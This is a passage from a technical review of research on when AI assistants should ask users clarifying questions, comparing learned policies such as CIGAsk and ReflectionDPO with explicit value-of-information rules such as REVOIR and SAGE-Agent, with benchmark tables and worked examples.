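Under this reward, asking scores 0.6 more than not asking when the request is ambiguous and 0.3 less when it is clear. By the formula for LookOut's thresholds, a model judged by this reward alone should ask whenever the probability that the request is ambiguous exceeds 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or one third. The trained model's threshold may differ, because the other rewards also favour useful questions and the training method rescales rewards. Li and colleagues fixed the cost of asking before training, making a needless question as bad as losing 0.3 of F1.

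### What each reward contributed

Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 example conversations that included clarifying questions, but the resulting model never asked a question on the PACIFIC test. They then applied reinforcement learning with different combinations of the three rewards.

| Training | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt that lets the model choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
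| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Rewards for the answer and CIG | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Rewards for the answer and when to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Rewarding only the answer barely taught the model to ask. The fine-tuned model never asked, so reinforcement learning probably had few conversations with questions to learn from. The reward for when to ask did the most to get the model to ask. CIG mainly made the questions more useful, raising F1 from 0.700 to 0.768 on requests where the model asked. Without the reward for when to ask, about twice as many questions failed. Often the model wrote a question and then answered it itself without waiting for the user.

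When Li and colleagues had the model in training score its own questions instead of using the frozen copy, F1 fell to 0.607, lower than with no CIG reward.

The trained model asks far more often about ambiguous requests than about clear ones. But clear requests outnumber ambiguous ones about five to one in PACIFIC, so at the rates in the table, roughly three in five of the model's questions would go to users whose request was already clear.

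Some of the smaller differences in the table may be chance, because Li and colleagues trained each version once. When they replaced the 0.3 in the reward for when to ask with 0.1 or 0.5, F1 was about 0.70, lower than the 0.736 they got without that reward. This is hard to explain unless results vary considerably from run to run. The rise in asking on ambiguous requests, from 17% to 87%, is too large to come from that variation.

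How often the assistant asked also depended on the underlying model. With the same rewards, Google's Gemma-2-9B asked questions on only 3.1% of clear requests and Zephyr-7B on 4.4%, compared with 26.0% for Qwen. A developer therefore can't tell from the rewards how often the finished assistant will bother people with questions. With an explicit rule, the developer at least knows the cost at which the assistant will decline to ask.

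### Computing, labels and simulated users

Reinforcement learning for the 7B model took about 22 hours on eight H100s, Nvidia chips for data centres. The trained model only has to write some brief reasoning and then a question or an answer, which takes far less computation than scoring candidate questions as BED-LLM does. The main practical argument for a learned policy is that a company with millions of users would quickly recover the cost of training.

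The labels may be harder to obtain. PACIFIC includes a label for whether each question is ambiguous, but most records of conversations with assistants don't. Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's sampled answers disagree, but they haven't tested this. The labels also don't reflect the stakes. The request to send Sam a report is ambiguous about the file format, and CIGAsk would reward asking about the format even if the user hardly cared which one was used.

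CIGAsk needs retraining for new kinds of request, although the same settings worked on two other datasets. On two sets of general-knowledge questions that it had not trained on, the model asked a clarifying question on 5.6% and 9.4% of requests and answered about as accurately as the original Qwen model.

The simulated user affects what the assistant learns. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with smaller models as the simulated user. A 7B model worked nearly as well, with an F1 of 0.783. With a 3B model, F1 fell to 0.677 and the assistant asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. In eight cases checked by hand, the 3B model's reply matched the user's intent only once. Asking less is reasonable when replies are unreliable, but an assistant that learns this from a poor simulated user will ask real people too little.

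Users also cannot always answer a question. *Asking What Matters*, a study of software engineering tasks, therefore rewards a model for asking questions that users can realistically answer, as well as for seeking information that predicts success. Its 8B model, which only asks the clarifying questions, matched GPT-5's rate of resolving tasks. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) describes a 7B model rewarded for drawing out information that users had not thought to mention. It beat OpenAI's o3-mini by 18% on automatic measures, and human annotators favoured its clarifying questions by 42%.

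### A policy that reads the cost of asking

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that learned policies typically assume a fixed cost to the user. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, answer this directly by writing the cost into the prompt. Their assistant can answer with its best guess, ask a clarifying question, or list the answers to several interpretations. The reward for a conversation is

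$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times (\text{questions}) - \beta \times (\text{words in the final answer}),$$

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and the prompt gives the values of α and β. A driver listening to spoken replies might want a high β, and somebody who dislikes follow-up questions a high α.

A user asks when the first Harry Potter came out, which could mean the book or the film. Guessing the book is right 85% of the time, while asking which one the user means or listing both dates always leads to the right answer. Listing both dates takes 15 extra words. The rewards below leave out the penalty for words that every option needs.

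| Prices | Guess | Ask | List both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap questions, expensive words (α = 2, β = 5) | 85 | 98 | 25 |
| Expensive questions, cheap words (α = 20, β = 0.1) | 85 | 80 | 98.5 |
| Both expensive (α = 20, β = 5) | 85 | 80 | 25 |

The best choice is different in each row, though the request and the assistant's uncertainty are the same.

The training uses self-play, in which one copy of Gemma-2-9B plays the user and another plays the assistant. For each request, they hold 192 conversations with randomly chosen prices and interpretations. The assistant can ask at most one question, so it has four possible plans: answer or list, with or without a question first. For each pair of prices, Berant and colleagues average each plan's reward across the interpretations, then fine-tune the assistant on the best conversations that followed the plan with the highest average. They do this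 three times.

Averaging matters because a lucky guess in one conversation can earn a high reward. It also brings the method close to VoI, because a plan with a question scores higher only if the question raises average accuracy by more than α. The training conversations therefore estimate the question's value, and the simulations replace a stated belief. The weakness is that the method treats all interpretations as equally likely. If nearly everyone means the same thing by a request, it overestimates the ambiguity, and the assistant learns to ask too readily.

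### Does the policy use the cost?

Prompting alone did not make the model ask less as the penalty for asking (α) rose. On AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the untrained model asked more often as α rose, and it ignored α when the prompt told it to reason about the reward first. The trained model asked less as α rose and listed fewer answers as β rose. The table below shows rewards averaged over all nine combinations of α and β.

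| Policy | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 1.3 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Always ask, then answer | −9.6 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Prompt with written reasoning | −20.1 | −5.0 | 33.0 | 52.1 |
| Trained policy | 6.6 | 31.4 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| Trained policy, best plan chosen in hindsight | 15.8 | 42.1 | 65.2 | 71.0 |

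Training also made the answers better, so better decisions about asking account for only part of this improvement. On clear PACIFIC questions, the trained policy scored 8 points higher on F1 and 8.8 points higher on reward than the untrained model that always answered directly.

Berant and colleagues trained the model with question prices of 0, 2 and 20, then also tested it at prices it had not seen. At the new prices, the asking rate interpolated smoothly between the rates at the neighbouring training prices. So a learned policy can work with more than one cost, at least for the cost of a single question. A developer can change how often this policy asks by editing a number in the prompt, and can check the effect by trying several prices and counting the questions.

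Berant and colleagues report how often the policy asked or listed several answers at the new prices, but not its rewards, so the policy may have asked the right number of questions about the wrong requests. Because the policy is limited to one question, it also never has to decide whether a second or third is worth the price, which was the hard part for the models in several earlier tests.

The prompt doesn't include the stakes, but prices can partly stand in for them. Doubling the value of an accurate answer has the same effect on the best plan as halving both prices. This substitution works only if the stakes rise equally for all mistakes. In the email example, higher stakes make sending the report to the wrong Sam much worse, while sending the wrong format remains a minor error. No pair of prices can represent that difference. The policy also can't choose to do nothing.

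Li and colleagues compare CIGAsk with this policy, using the same Gemma model. On PACIFIC, CIGAsk had an F1 of 0.774 and asked about 81% of ambiguous requests, while the other policy had an F1 of 0.726 and asked about 43%. The comparison is unfair to Berant and colleagues because their figures are averages over all the prices. In a third of those conversations, the prompt set the price of a question at 20 points, so the policy was often right not to ask. The two groups also used different test sets. CIGAsk may be the better choice for an assistant with one fixed price per question, but this comparison doesn't show that.

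### Giving the model the probabilities

Stating the penalty for each action in the prompt doesn't always teach a model to take it into account. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write code that reads a data file of unknown format. The model could first test for one detail of the format, such as the character that separates the columns, or run its code immediately and see whether it worked. Each test or run reduced the final reward by a factor stated in the prompt. When the penalty for running code is small, a good guess is often better than a test. But the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning always tested first, whatever the penalties.

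The training method may explain this. Berant and colleagues compare all four plans at each pair of prices and train on the winner, so the training data include each plan wherever it is best. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the better attempts among those the model makes, so a model that always tests first gets no examples of another plan doing better.

Ding and colleagues then trained a small separate model to predict a file's format from its name, and put its predicted probabilities in the prompt. After the same reinforcement learning, the main model changed its strategy as the costs changed. The average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268, but that average includes the cost settings where testing first was already right.

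They also tested the method on two other tasks. One was a trivia test with 1,000 questions, in which the model could answer from memory or take a deduction from its reward to search for a relevant text. Its stated confidence had an average calibration error of 62 points, and a correction learned from other questions reduced this to 3. Showing the model its corrected confidence raised its average reward from 0.283 to 0.293 without further training.

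The third task is a puzzle with three boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1. The model can either name a box and finish, or first open a box to check it, which multiplies the eventual reward by a known factor. Suppose the boxes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of containing the prize. With a factor of 0.5, the model should name the likeliest box, for an expected reward of 0.6. With a factor of 0.9, it should check boxes until it knows where the prize is, for an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.864. When the prompt stated the probabilities and the model reasoned in writing before acting, it followed the best strategy in 94% of cases, compared with 20% without the written reasoning.

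This combines the two approaches. The probabilities are explicit, so a person can check or correct them, but the model does the weighing. The puzzle shows that even a small model can do the weighing well. However, none of the three tasks involves asking a person. Unlike a test or a search, a user can lose patience or misunderstand the question, so the results may not carry over to an assistant that asks its user.

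### When training settles on one question

Reinforcement learning can also make a model stop asking questions it already knew to ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses conversations between shoppers and an assistant, in which a request such as "What size is that jacket?" may refer to several objects. The assistant sees a list of candidates and can ask up to three questions, for example about the object's brand or its location in the shop. The reward is 1 for a correct choice and -1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question asked.

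Without training, Qwen2.5-7B asked nothing in 74% of the ambiguous cases. It replied with a question in 52% of the clear cases, but most of its questions were offers to do something, such as add the item to the cart. Khebour and Krishnaswamy then trained it to imitate an ideal questioner, a program that knows which object the shopper means and always asks the question that best divides the remaining candidates. The trained model asked the right number of questions in 98% of test cases, and its average reward was 0.938.

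Khebour and Krishnaswamy continued from there with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Li and colleagues and Ding and colleagues also use. GRPO has the model attempt the same case several times and reinforces the attempts with above-average rewards. They ran it five times with different random seeds. In one run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training cases. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or more, and its average reward had fallen to 0.881.

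The skipped questions had a VoI far above their cost. When two equally likely objects remain, a guess has an expected reward of 0. A question that separates them raises this to 1, so its VoI is ten times its cost, and an explicit VoI rule with the right probabilities would ask it.

Two features of the training probably contributed. Only about a tenth of the training cases needed more than one question, so the model lost little on average by stopping early. GRPO also gave every message in a conversation the same credit. If the model asked one useful question and one redundant one, training reinforced or discouraged both equally. CIGAsk's separate reward for each question addresses the second problem, but Li and colleagues did not report how it performs on requests that need several questions.

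In the proposed method, the imitating model is frozen and writes both a possible question and a possible answer at each turn. A smaller trained component chooses between them using an explicit belief, which consists of the objects that still fit the shopper's replies and figures calculated from them, such as how much uncertainty the question would leave. The method's average reward was 0.940 or 0.941 in each of the five runs. In cases that needed three or more questions, it asked the right number 83% of the time, compared with 67% for imitation and 35% on average for GRPO, though there were only 48 such cases.

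More than 99% of the component's decisions follow the rule of asking as long as more than one object remains. A programmer could have written this rule in one line, but training the component took 18 to 19 hours on one graphics processor. The rule is right only for low costs. If a question cost more than 1, guessing between two objects would be better than asking. Neither the imitating model nor the component would adjust to a higher cost, because the cost was 0.1 throughout training and the prompts did not mention it.

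## REVOIR against a fine-tuned policy

Dong and colleagues compared their value-of-information (VoI) rule only with untrained alternatives. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compare an explicit rule, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), with a policy trained to ask. REVOIR needs no training and, unlike most work on asking, takes into account that a user can say when an answer is wrong.

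### How REVOIR decides

Suppose a user asks "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th Street?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake, and there are television versions too. Before each move, REVOIR goes through four steps, all with the same language model.

1. The model writes five things the user might mean, each with a different correct answer. It rates from 0 to 10 how well each one fits the conversation, and a program rescales the ratings to add up to 1. These weights are the belief.
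2. The model drafts an answer and scores it from 0 to 10 against each possible meaning. The average of these scores, weighted by the belief, is the value of answering now.
3. The model writes five clarifying questions. For each question and each possible meaning, it imagines the user's reply, revises the belief, drafts a new answer and scores that.
4. The program averages the scores for each question and subtracts the costs. REVOIR asks the best question if it is worth more than answering now.

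REVOIR's internal reward model does the scoring in the second and third steps. Its scores stand in for the user's satisfaction, which the assistant can't observe before it answers.

Dong and colleagues' program needs a short list of possible answers to each question. REVOIR samples replies instead, so it can estimate the value of an open question such as "What are you trying to find out?" REVOIR's weights are cruder than those Bayes' rule would give. A rating of 5 means that the conversation gives no evidence for or against a meaning, so if one meaning is rated 10 and the other four are each rated 5, the top-rated meaning has a weight of only a third.

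The penalty depends on how many words the user reads and writes. Users set a budget for each, such as 100 words of reading and 50 of writing. The penalty is zero within the budget, then rises to 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the budget. The paper describes the budget as applying to each message, but the program probably counts words over the whole conversation, because REVOIR asked more questions as the reading budget rose towards 400 words, and clarifying questions are never that long.

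If the user can correct a wrong answer, answering has a second benefit, because the correction shows what the user meant. REVOIR takes the probability of a correction to be 1 − w, where w is the weight of the likeliest meaning. The value of answering is then approximately

$$V_{\text{answer}} \approx S_{\text{now}} + (1 - w)\,(S_{\text{after}} - c),$$

where S_now is the expected score of the draft, S_after is the expected score of a second answer written after a correction, and c is the cost of the correction to the user.

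Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the 1947 film, 0.3 for the remake and 0.1 for a television version. The right actor scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1. If the first answer is final, answering "Edmund Gwenn" has an expected score of 0.6 and asking "Which version?" has 0.9, so REVOIR asks. If the user can correct the answer, answering first scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so REVOIR answers. As long as a question and a correction subtract the same amount, answering first is always better in this example, because some users will have nothing to correct. If a wrong answer also did harm of its own, say a penalty of 0.2, answering first would score 0.88 and asking would be better again.

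### How ReflectionDPO learns to ask

The fine-tuned policy comes from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), a paper on household robots that learn people's preferences by asking. Its method, ReflectionDPO, has a student model attempt a task such as making breakfast. At each step, a teacher model that has the user's full list of preferences gives the action it would take.

The student can't simply copy the teacher, because it may have seen nothing that explains an action such as adding almonds to the cereal. Patel and colleagues therefore prompt the student with its own action and the teacher's, and have it write a question that might have helped, such as which toppings the user likes. They measure how much the question raises the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action. If the rise is large enough, they use the question as the training example. Otherwise they use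 the teacher's action, unless the student gives it too low a probability. Training then makes the student favour the chosen step over the one it originally took.

This is similar to CIGAsk's reward for counterfactual information gain, which also measures how much an exchange raises the probability of the right outcome. Without the step that generates questions, the trained model asked roughly one question per task and satisfied fewer preferences than a model with no training. The method does not penalize questions, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the trained policy asks more questions than it needs to.

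### Answering ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, 2,000 questions whose right answers depend on what the user means. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a particular meaning in mind and scores the final answer from 0 to 1 against a reference answer. The assistant can ask up to ten questions. In one version of the test, the assistant's first answer is final.

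To compare VoI with expected information gain (EIG), the researchers built REIGN, which has the same belief, prompts and costs as REVOIR but scores questions by EIG. A second baseline uses the same belief and asks until the belief's entropy falls below a threshold tuned on separate data. A third, ReAct, prompts a model to write down a thought before each action and has no explicit belief. The researchers also adapted ReflectionDPO to this task and used it to train Llama-3.1-8B.

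With GPT-5.4-mini, the EIG twin and the entropy threshold gave answers about as good as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. They asked more even though the prompt tells the model to merge meanings that share an answer, which already removes some questions that would clarify the meaning without changing the answer.

The paper gives fuller figures for Llama-3.1-8B. REVOIR and its twin each ran with seven word budgets, and the table shows results for the smallest and largest. The last two columns are for the version in which the user can correct the answer.

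| Method | Questions | Score | Questions and corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 | – | – |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| ReflectionDPO, adapted | 3.3 | 0.451 | 5.0 | 0.493 |
| EIG twin, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| EIG twin, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
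| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Model given the reference answer | 0 | 0.619 | – | – |

The scores cover a narrow range, since even a model that rewords the reference answer gets only 0.619. REVOIR's best score with no corrections therefore closes just under half the gap between answering immediately and knowing the answer. The EIG version's score stopped improving after about five questions, but it went on to ask nine when its budget allowed.

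REVOIR's main advantage over ReAct is that it asks fewer questions. It scored about the same with half as many, and when it asked about as many as ReAct, its score was only 0.003 higher. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how burdensome a question is. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty from the score for each question and pick the best setting of each method. REVOIR leads once the penalty exceeds 0.008. By the figures in the table, answering immediately beats all seven REVOIR settings once the penalty exceeds about 0.022. A user who dislikes questions that much would need a smaller word budget than any in the test.

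The adapted ReflectionDPO did worse than answering immediately. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suspect the training signal, which favoured questions that made a short Wikipedia extract more probable and may have little to do with writing a good full answer. They also had only 2,669 training examples after filtering. The result shows that the method is hard to move to a new task, but it is weak evidence of how well a policy designed for this task would do.

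They also made the simulated user brush off some questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's imagined users never give. As they raised the share of such replies to as much as 90%, ReAct's scores fell, while those of REVOIR and its twin held up.

### When the user can correct the answer

When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions with every budget. The total of questions and corrections also fell with six of the seven budgets, from 5.6 to 3.9 with the largest. With the smallest budget, the total rose from 1.9 to 2.2 because REVOIR was already asking few questions and the user now made 1.25 corrections on average. The total rose for every other method. The entropy threshold did worst because it can't take into account that a correction might burden the user less than another question.

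The EIG twin with a medium budget had the best score in this version, 0.577, with 6.9 questions and corrections. REVOIR's best score was 0.569, with 3.6.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the simulated user with nine people, who read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations. The readers would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, in some cases because the readers missed a conflict with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore make fewer corrections than the simulated one, which would make answering first more attractive.

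The same people also compared REVOIR's answers with ReAct's. They called 39 of the 96 pairs equally good, and their preference matched the automatic score in 41 of the other 57. The paper doesn't report which method they preferred. Differences of 0.01 in the automatic score are probably too small for a user to notice.

### Reasoning effort and asking

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers think the models use the extra effort to write a better answer, not to decide whether to ask.

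Gemini sometimes dealt with ambiguity by covering several interpretations in one answer. Asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions, while GPT-5.4-mini named only Edmund Gwenn. With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini's immediate answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, including REVOIR. The scoring doesn't penalise length, so this comparison leaves out the effort of reading a long answer. The policy trained by Berant and colleagues could account for that effort through its penalty for each word.

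Models that search the web also ask few questions. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested models on 211 searches containing 463 vague or mistaken points, about 2.2 per search. They used the highest reasoning setting wherever a model had one, but no model averaged more than 0.84 questions per search. A prompt warning that requests might be ambiguous raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average from 0.81 to 1.40 questions and its accuracy from 40.8% to 53.1%. The same warning nearly doubled the number of questions Claude Opus 4.7 asked but left its accuracy about the same.

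### Making breakfast for people with hidden preferences

The second test is ADAPT, the household benchmark that Patel and colleagues built for ReflectionDPO. It has eight breakfast tasks, such as making cereal and coffee, and 16 invented people with about 14 preferences each. One person is vegan and eats at a standing desk, and another likes a hint of cardamom in tea. About five or six preferences apply to each task. The robot works in a simulated home described in text, and a language model that is given the person's preferences answers its questions. Code then checks which preferences the breakfast satisfied. If the robot leaves out part of the task, such as the tea in "tea and toast", every preference about that part counts as violated.

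Here REVOIR has to judge a whole plan rather than a single answer. The model writes a plan, predicts the resulting state of the kitchen, and judges whether that state satisfies each preference the person might have. REVOIR asks all its questions before the robot starts. It was run with two kinds of belief about the person's preferences. A joint belief consists of six complete preference profiles, each with a weight. A factored belief is a list of 16 statements, such as "prefers butter over oil", each with a probability.

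Patel and colleagues trained ReflectionDPO on 12 of the people and tested it on those 12 and on the other four, repeating this with four different splits. The table gives the percentage of preferences satisfied. All the methods use Llama-3.1-70B.

| Method | People in training set | New people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5 | 28.6 | 0 |
| Untrained model | 34.7 | 34.3 | 2.3 |
| ReAct | 36.1 | 36.8 | 2.3 |
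| ReflectionDPO | 44.1 | 42.9 | 9.7 |
| Ask before every action | 52.1 | 50.8 | 22 |
| REVOIR, joint belief, no examples | 35.0 | 33.0 | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, factored belief, no examples | 51.5 | 49.5 | 2.1 |
| REVOIR, factored belief, with examples | 58.8 | 56.0 | 2.1 |
| Model given the preferences | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0 |

With examples in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than ReflectionDPO and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did better than a model that asked 22 questions, including some the robot could have answered itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

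### How fair the comparison is

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues copied the figures for the other methods from the earlier paper instead of rerunning them. They kept the same language model, simulated user and scoring, which reduces the problem. REVOIR was probably at a disadvantage because it asked all its questions in advance, so it could not ask about what the robot found in the cupboards. ReflectionDPO tends to look around first and then ask follow-up questions, such as which kind of nuts to use.

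The examples give REVOIR a bigger advantage. They are the complete preference lists of the 12 people in the training set, and REVOIR's prompts include them throughout the questioning. When the robot serves one of those 12, that person's list is in the prompt, so the 56.0% for new people is the more meaningful result. Even for new people, the lists show which preferences are common. For example, at least eight of the 16 people want vegetables with their eggs. ReflectionDPO also learned from the 12 people, but only through practice conversations, and the student never saw their lists. Without examples, REVOIR's lead over ReflectionDPO falls to about seven points.

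Much of that lead depends on how REVOIR stores its belief. With a joint belief and no examples, it did no better than the untrained model, although it used the same rule for deciding when to ask. With the factored belief, the model lists 16 specific preferences covering the whole meal, including side dishes, drinks and toppings, and the robot sees this list while it cooks. The list might improve the breakfast even before the user answers a question. The researchers didn't test a version of REVOIR that forms the belief but asks no questions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the two questions. They also didn't run the EIG twin on this benchmark.

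The small number of questions also doesn't show how well either method balances a user's time against a better breakfast, because neither had a realistic penalty for asking. REVOIR's penalty was only 0.0005 per question, or 0.05 percentage points of satisfied preferences, which the researchers included just to prevent endless questioning. It still stopped after two questions on average, when it estimated that no further question would gain even that much. A model that had all the preferences did nearly ten points better for new people, which suggests that REVOIR undervalued further questions.

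In ADAPT, as in BED-LLM's main tests, the same model plays the user and predicts the user's replies. This gives REVOIR an advantage over the other methods, which don't predict replies, but it would not have that advantage with a real person. The test with ambiguous questions is stricter because a different model plays the user.

REVOIR also uses more computing. On the ambiguous questions, Llama-3.1-8B used 10,600 to 21,500 tokens per conversation with REVOIR, compared with 2,600 with ReAct and 74,000 with a majority vote among 20 ReAct attempts at each turn. The figures for REVOIR look too low for the method as described, which has to score a new draft after each of 25 imagined replies, using instructions about 140 words long. Over the three turns of a conversation with two questions, that scoring alone should take roughly 14,000 input tokens, but the paper reports 7,000 in total. Either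 the program takes shortcuts or the count leaves something out. For ADAPT, where each imagined reply requires a new plan and a new prediction of the kitchen, the paper gives no token counts.

### A trained policy that beat a VoI rule

Another comparison, in *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), came out the other way. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B by running each conversation forward from the same point in two ways. In one, the assistant first asks a particular question, and in the other it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking a different question. The difference between the final results is the question's value for that assistant. A small separate model, the controller, learns to predict this difference, and the assistant learns from the same results. In use, the assistant asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

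CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. The comparison included a value-of-information (VoI) rule adapted from Dong and colleagues, with a threshold tuned on separate data. On a travel task, CLEAT scored 63.7%, the VoI rule 49.2% and the untrained model 26.7%. On another task, the VoI rule scored 39.0%, ten percentage points below the untrained model. The 4-billion-parameter model may have been too weak to estimate probabilities well, which would hurt an explicit rule most. CLEAT avoids this problem because it learns from what happened after a question. Its values also account for the chance that the assistant may misuse an answer, whereas the standard VoI formula assumes that the assistant will choose the best action.

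The same study gives further evidence for VoI over information gain. The researchers compared ways of picking which questions to try out during training, and picking by predicted value gave better results than picking by information gain in all six settings. In two settings, information gain did worse than no guidance, by 3.3 and 2.0 points, perhaps because informative questions used up turns that the assistant needed for the task.

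CLEAT and REVOIR were not tested against each other. Each outperformed a competing method that the paper's own researchers had adapted to a new task, and the adapted method sometimes did worse than a model with no help. The stronger evidence for REVOIR is that it outperformed the original ReflectionDPO on the benchmark ReflectionDPO's developers designed.

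## Tool calls: one measure used as a rule and as a training reward

REVOIR needs a language model to guess what the user might have left out. When an assistant calls a tool, such as a booking service or a database, the tool's description supplies much of this information by listing the parameters a call needs and often the values each one accepts. A flight-booking function might need a date, two airports, a payment card and a travel class, which must be economy, business or first. If the user hasn't mentioned a class, the assistant knows that it is missing and what the three possible answers are.

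Rao and Daumé (2018) made early use of the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) for clarification in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*. They trained a neural network on posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange to rank questions by how useful their answers were likely to be. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) apply EVPI to tool parameters. Their system, SAGE-Agent, chooses questions by EVPI, and they also use the underlying probabilities to train models.

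### From blanks to probabilities

For each request, a language model proposes possible tool calls and leaves blank any parameter it can't determine. A program then gives each parameter a probability: 1 if the call contains a value, 1 divided by the number of permitted values if it is blank, or 0.0001 if it is blank and could be almost anything, such as a name. The program multiplies these probabilities together for each call, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across the calls.

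The language model never has to output a probability, which avoids the main weakness of Dong and colleagues' rule. But the program then has no information about people's habits, so it gives first class and economy the same probability. It also treats parameters as independent, as Dong and colleagues' flight prompts do.

The model next writes five questions and marks which parameters each one covers. The score of a question q is

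$$\mathrm{score}(q) = \sum_{m} \max_{c \in C_m} p(c) \;-\; \max_{c} p(c) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{a} n_a,$$

where p(c) is the probability of call c, C_m is the group of calls that would remain after answer m, and n_a is the number of times the agent has already asked about parameter a. The first two terms are the value of information (VoI) with one-step lookahead, when the right call is worth 1 and any other call 0. Suri and colleagues call this EVPI because they assume that an answer settles the parameters it covers.

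The last term penalizes repeated questions about the same parameter, with λ set to 0.5 in the main tests. The first question about each parameter carries no penalty. The agent makes the most likely call when that call's probability reaches a set threshold, when the best score falls below a tenth of that probability, or when it has no questions left.

### A booking with two gaps

Suppose a user asks for a flight to London on Tuesday, and the assistant knows everything except the class and which of two registered cards to charge. Six complete calls fit the request, each with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. (The example lists complete calls because an incomplete call that was the only candidate would get a probability of 1 after rescaling, and no question would seem worth asking.)

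| Question | Chance of the right call after the answer | VoI |
|---|---|---|
| Which class? | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| Which card? | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| Which class, and which card? | 1 | 0.83 |

If the double question is among the five, the agent asks it, because the rule doesn't account for the extra effort of answering it. Otherwise the agent asks about the class. If the user says "economy", two calls remain, and the question about the card has a value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The agent asks it and then books the flight.

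If the user answers "not economy", four calls remain, each with probability 0.25. Asking about the class again is worth 0.25, but the penalty for repetition is 0.5, so the agent asks about the card instead. The answer leaves business and first class equally likely. A second question about the class would be worth 0.5 and carry a penalty of 0.5, so its score is zero and the agent books one of the two at random. The fares might differ by thousands of dollars, but the formula counts every wrong call as equally bad.

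The rule also does little to decide whether a first question is worth asking. When all the remaining calls are equally likely, asking about a parameter with k possible values is worth k − 1 times the probability of the best call, which is always above the stopping threshold of a tenth of that probability. So the agent will ask about every gap once, however trivial, if it has questions left. The important judgement happens earlier, when the language model leaves a parameter blank or fills in a default such as economy.

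### How well the rule worked

Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, a test with tools for documents, cars, share trading, travel and files. It has 213 ambiguous requests, 241 explicit requests that include everything needed, and 198 infeasible requests that would cause an error if the agent carried them out as written. A language model plays the user and can make follow-up requests. Coverage is the percentage of the expected tool calls that the agent made with the right parameters. The table gives results with GPT-4o.

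| Method | Ambiguous: coverage | Questions | Explicit: coverage | Questions | Infeasible: coverage | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with a tool for asking | 42.9 | 2.68 | 61.2 | 2.15 | 58.9 | 2.21 |
| Prompt to look for ambiguity first | 54.3 | 2.07 | 67.0 | 2.14 | 61.5 | 2.43 |
| Most even split (Kobalczyk and colleagues) | 45.6 | 3.42 | 67.0 | 2.94 | 65.3 | 2.63 |
| ReAct with the parameter lists | 55.7 | 2.56 | 68.1 | 2.10 | 61.5 | 2.03 |
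| SAGE-Agent | 59.7 | 1.39 | 71.7 | 1.08 | 67.3 | 1.26 |

The paper's main result is 7–39% higher coverage on ambiguous requests, a relative gain equal to 4 to 17 percentage points. The 4-point lead over ReAct with the parameter lists could partly be chance because coverage varies a great deal between requests. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, SAGE-Agent led the best rival by only 2 points. The drop in questions is large enough to be convincing. But SAGE-Agent still asked about one question per conversation when the original request was complete, although some of those questions may have concerned follow-up requests.

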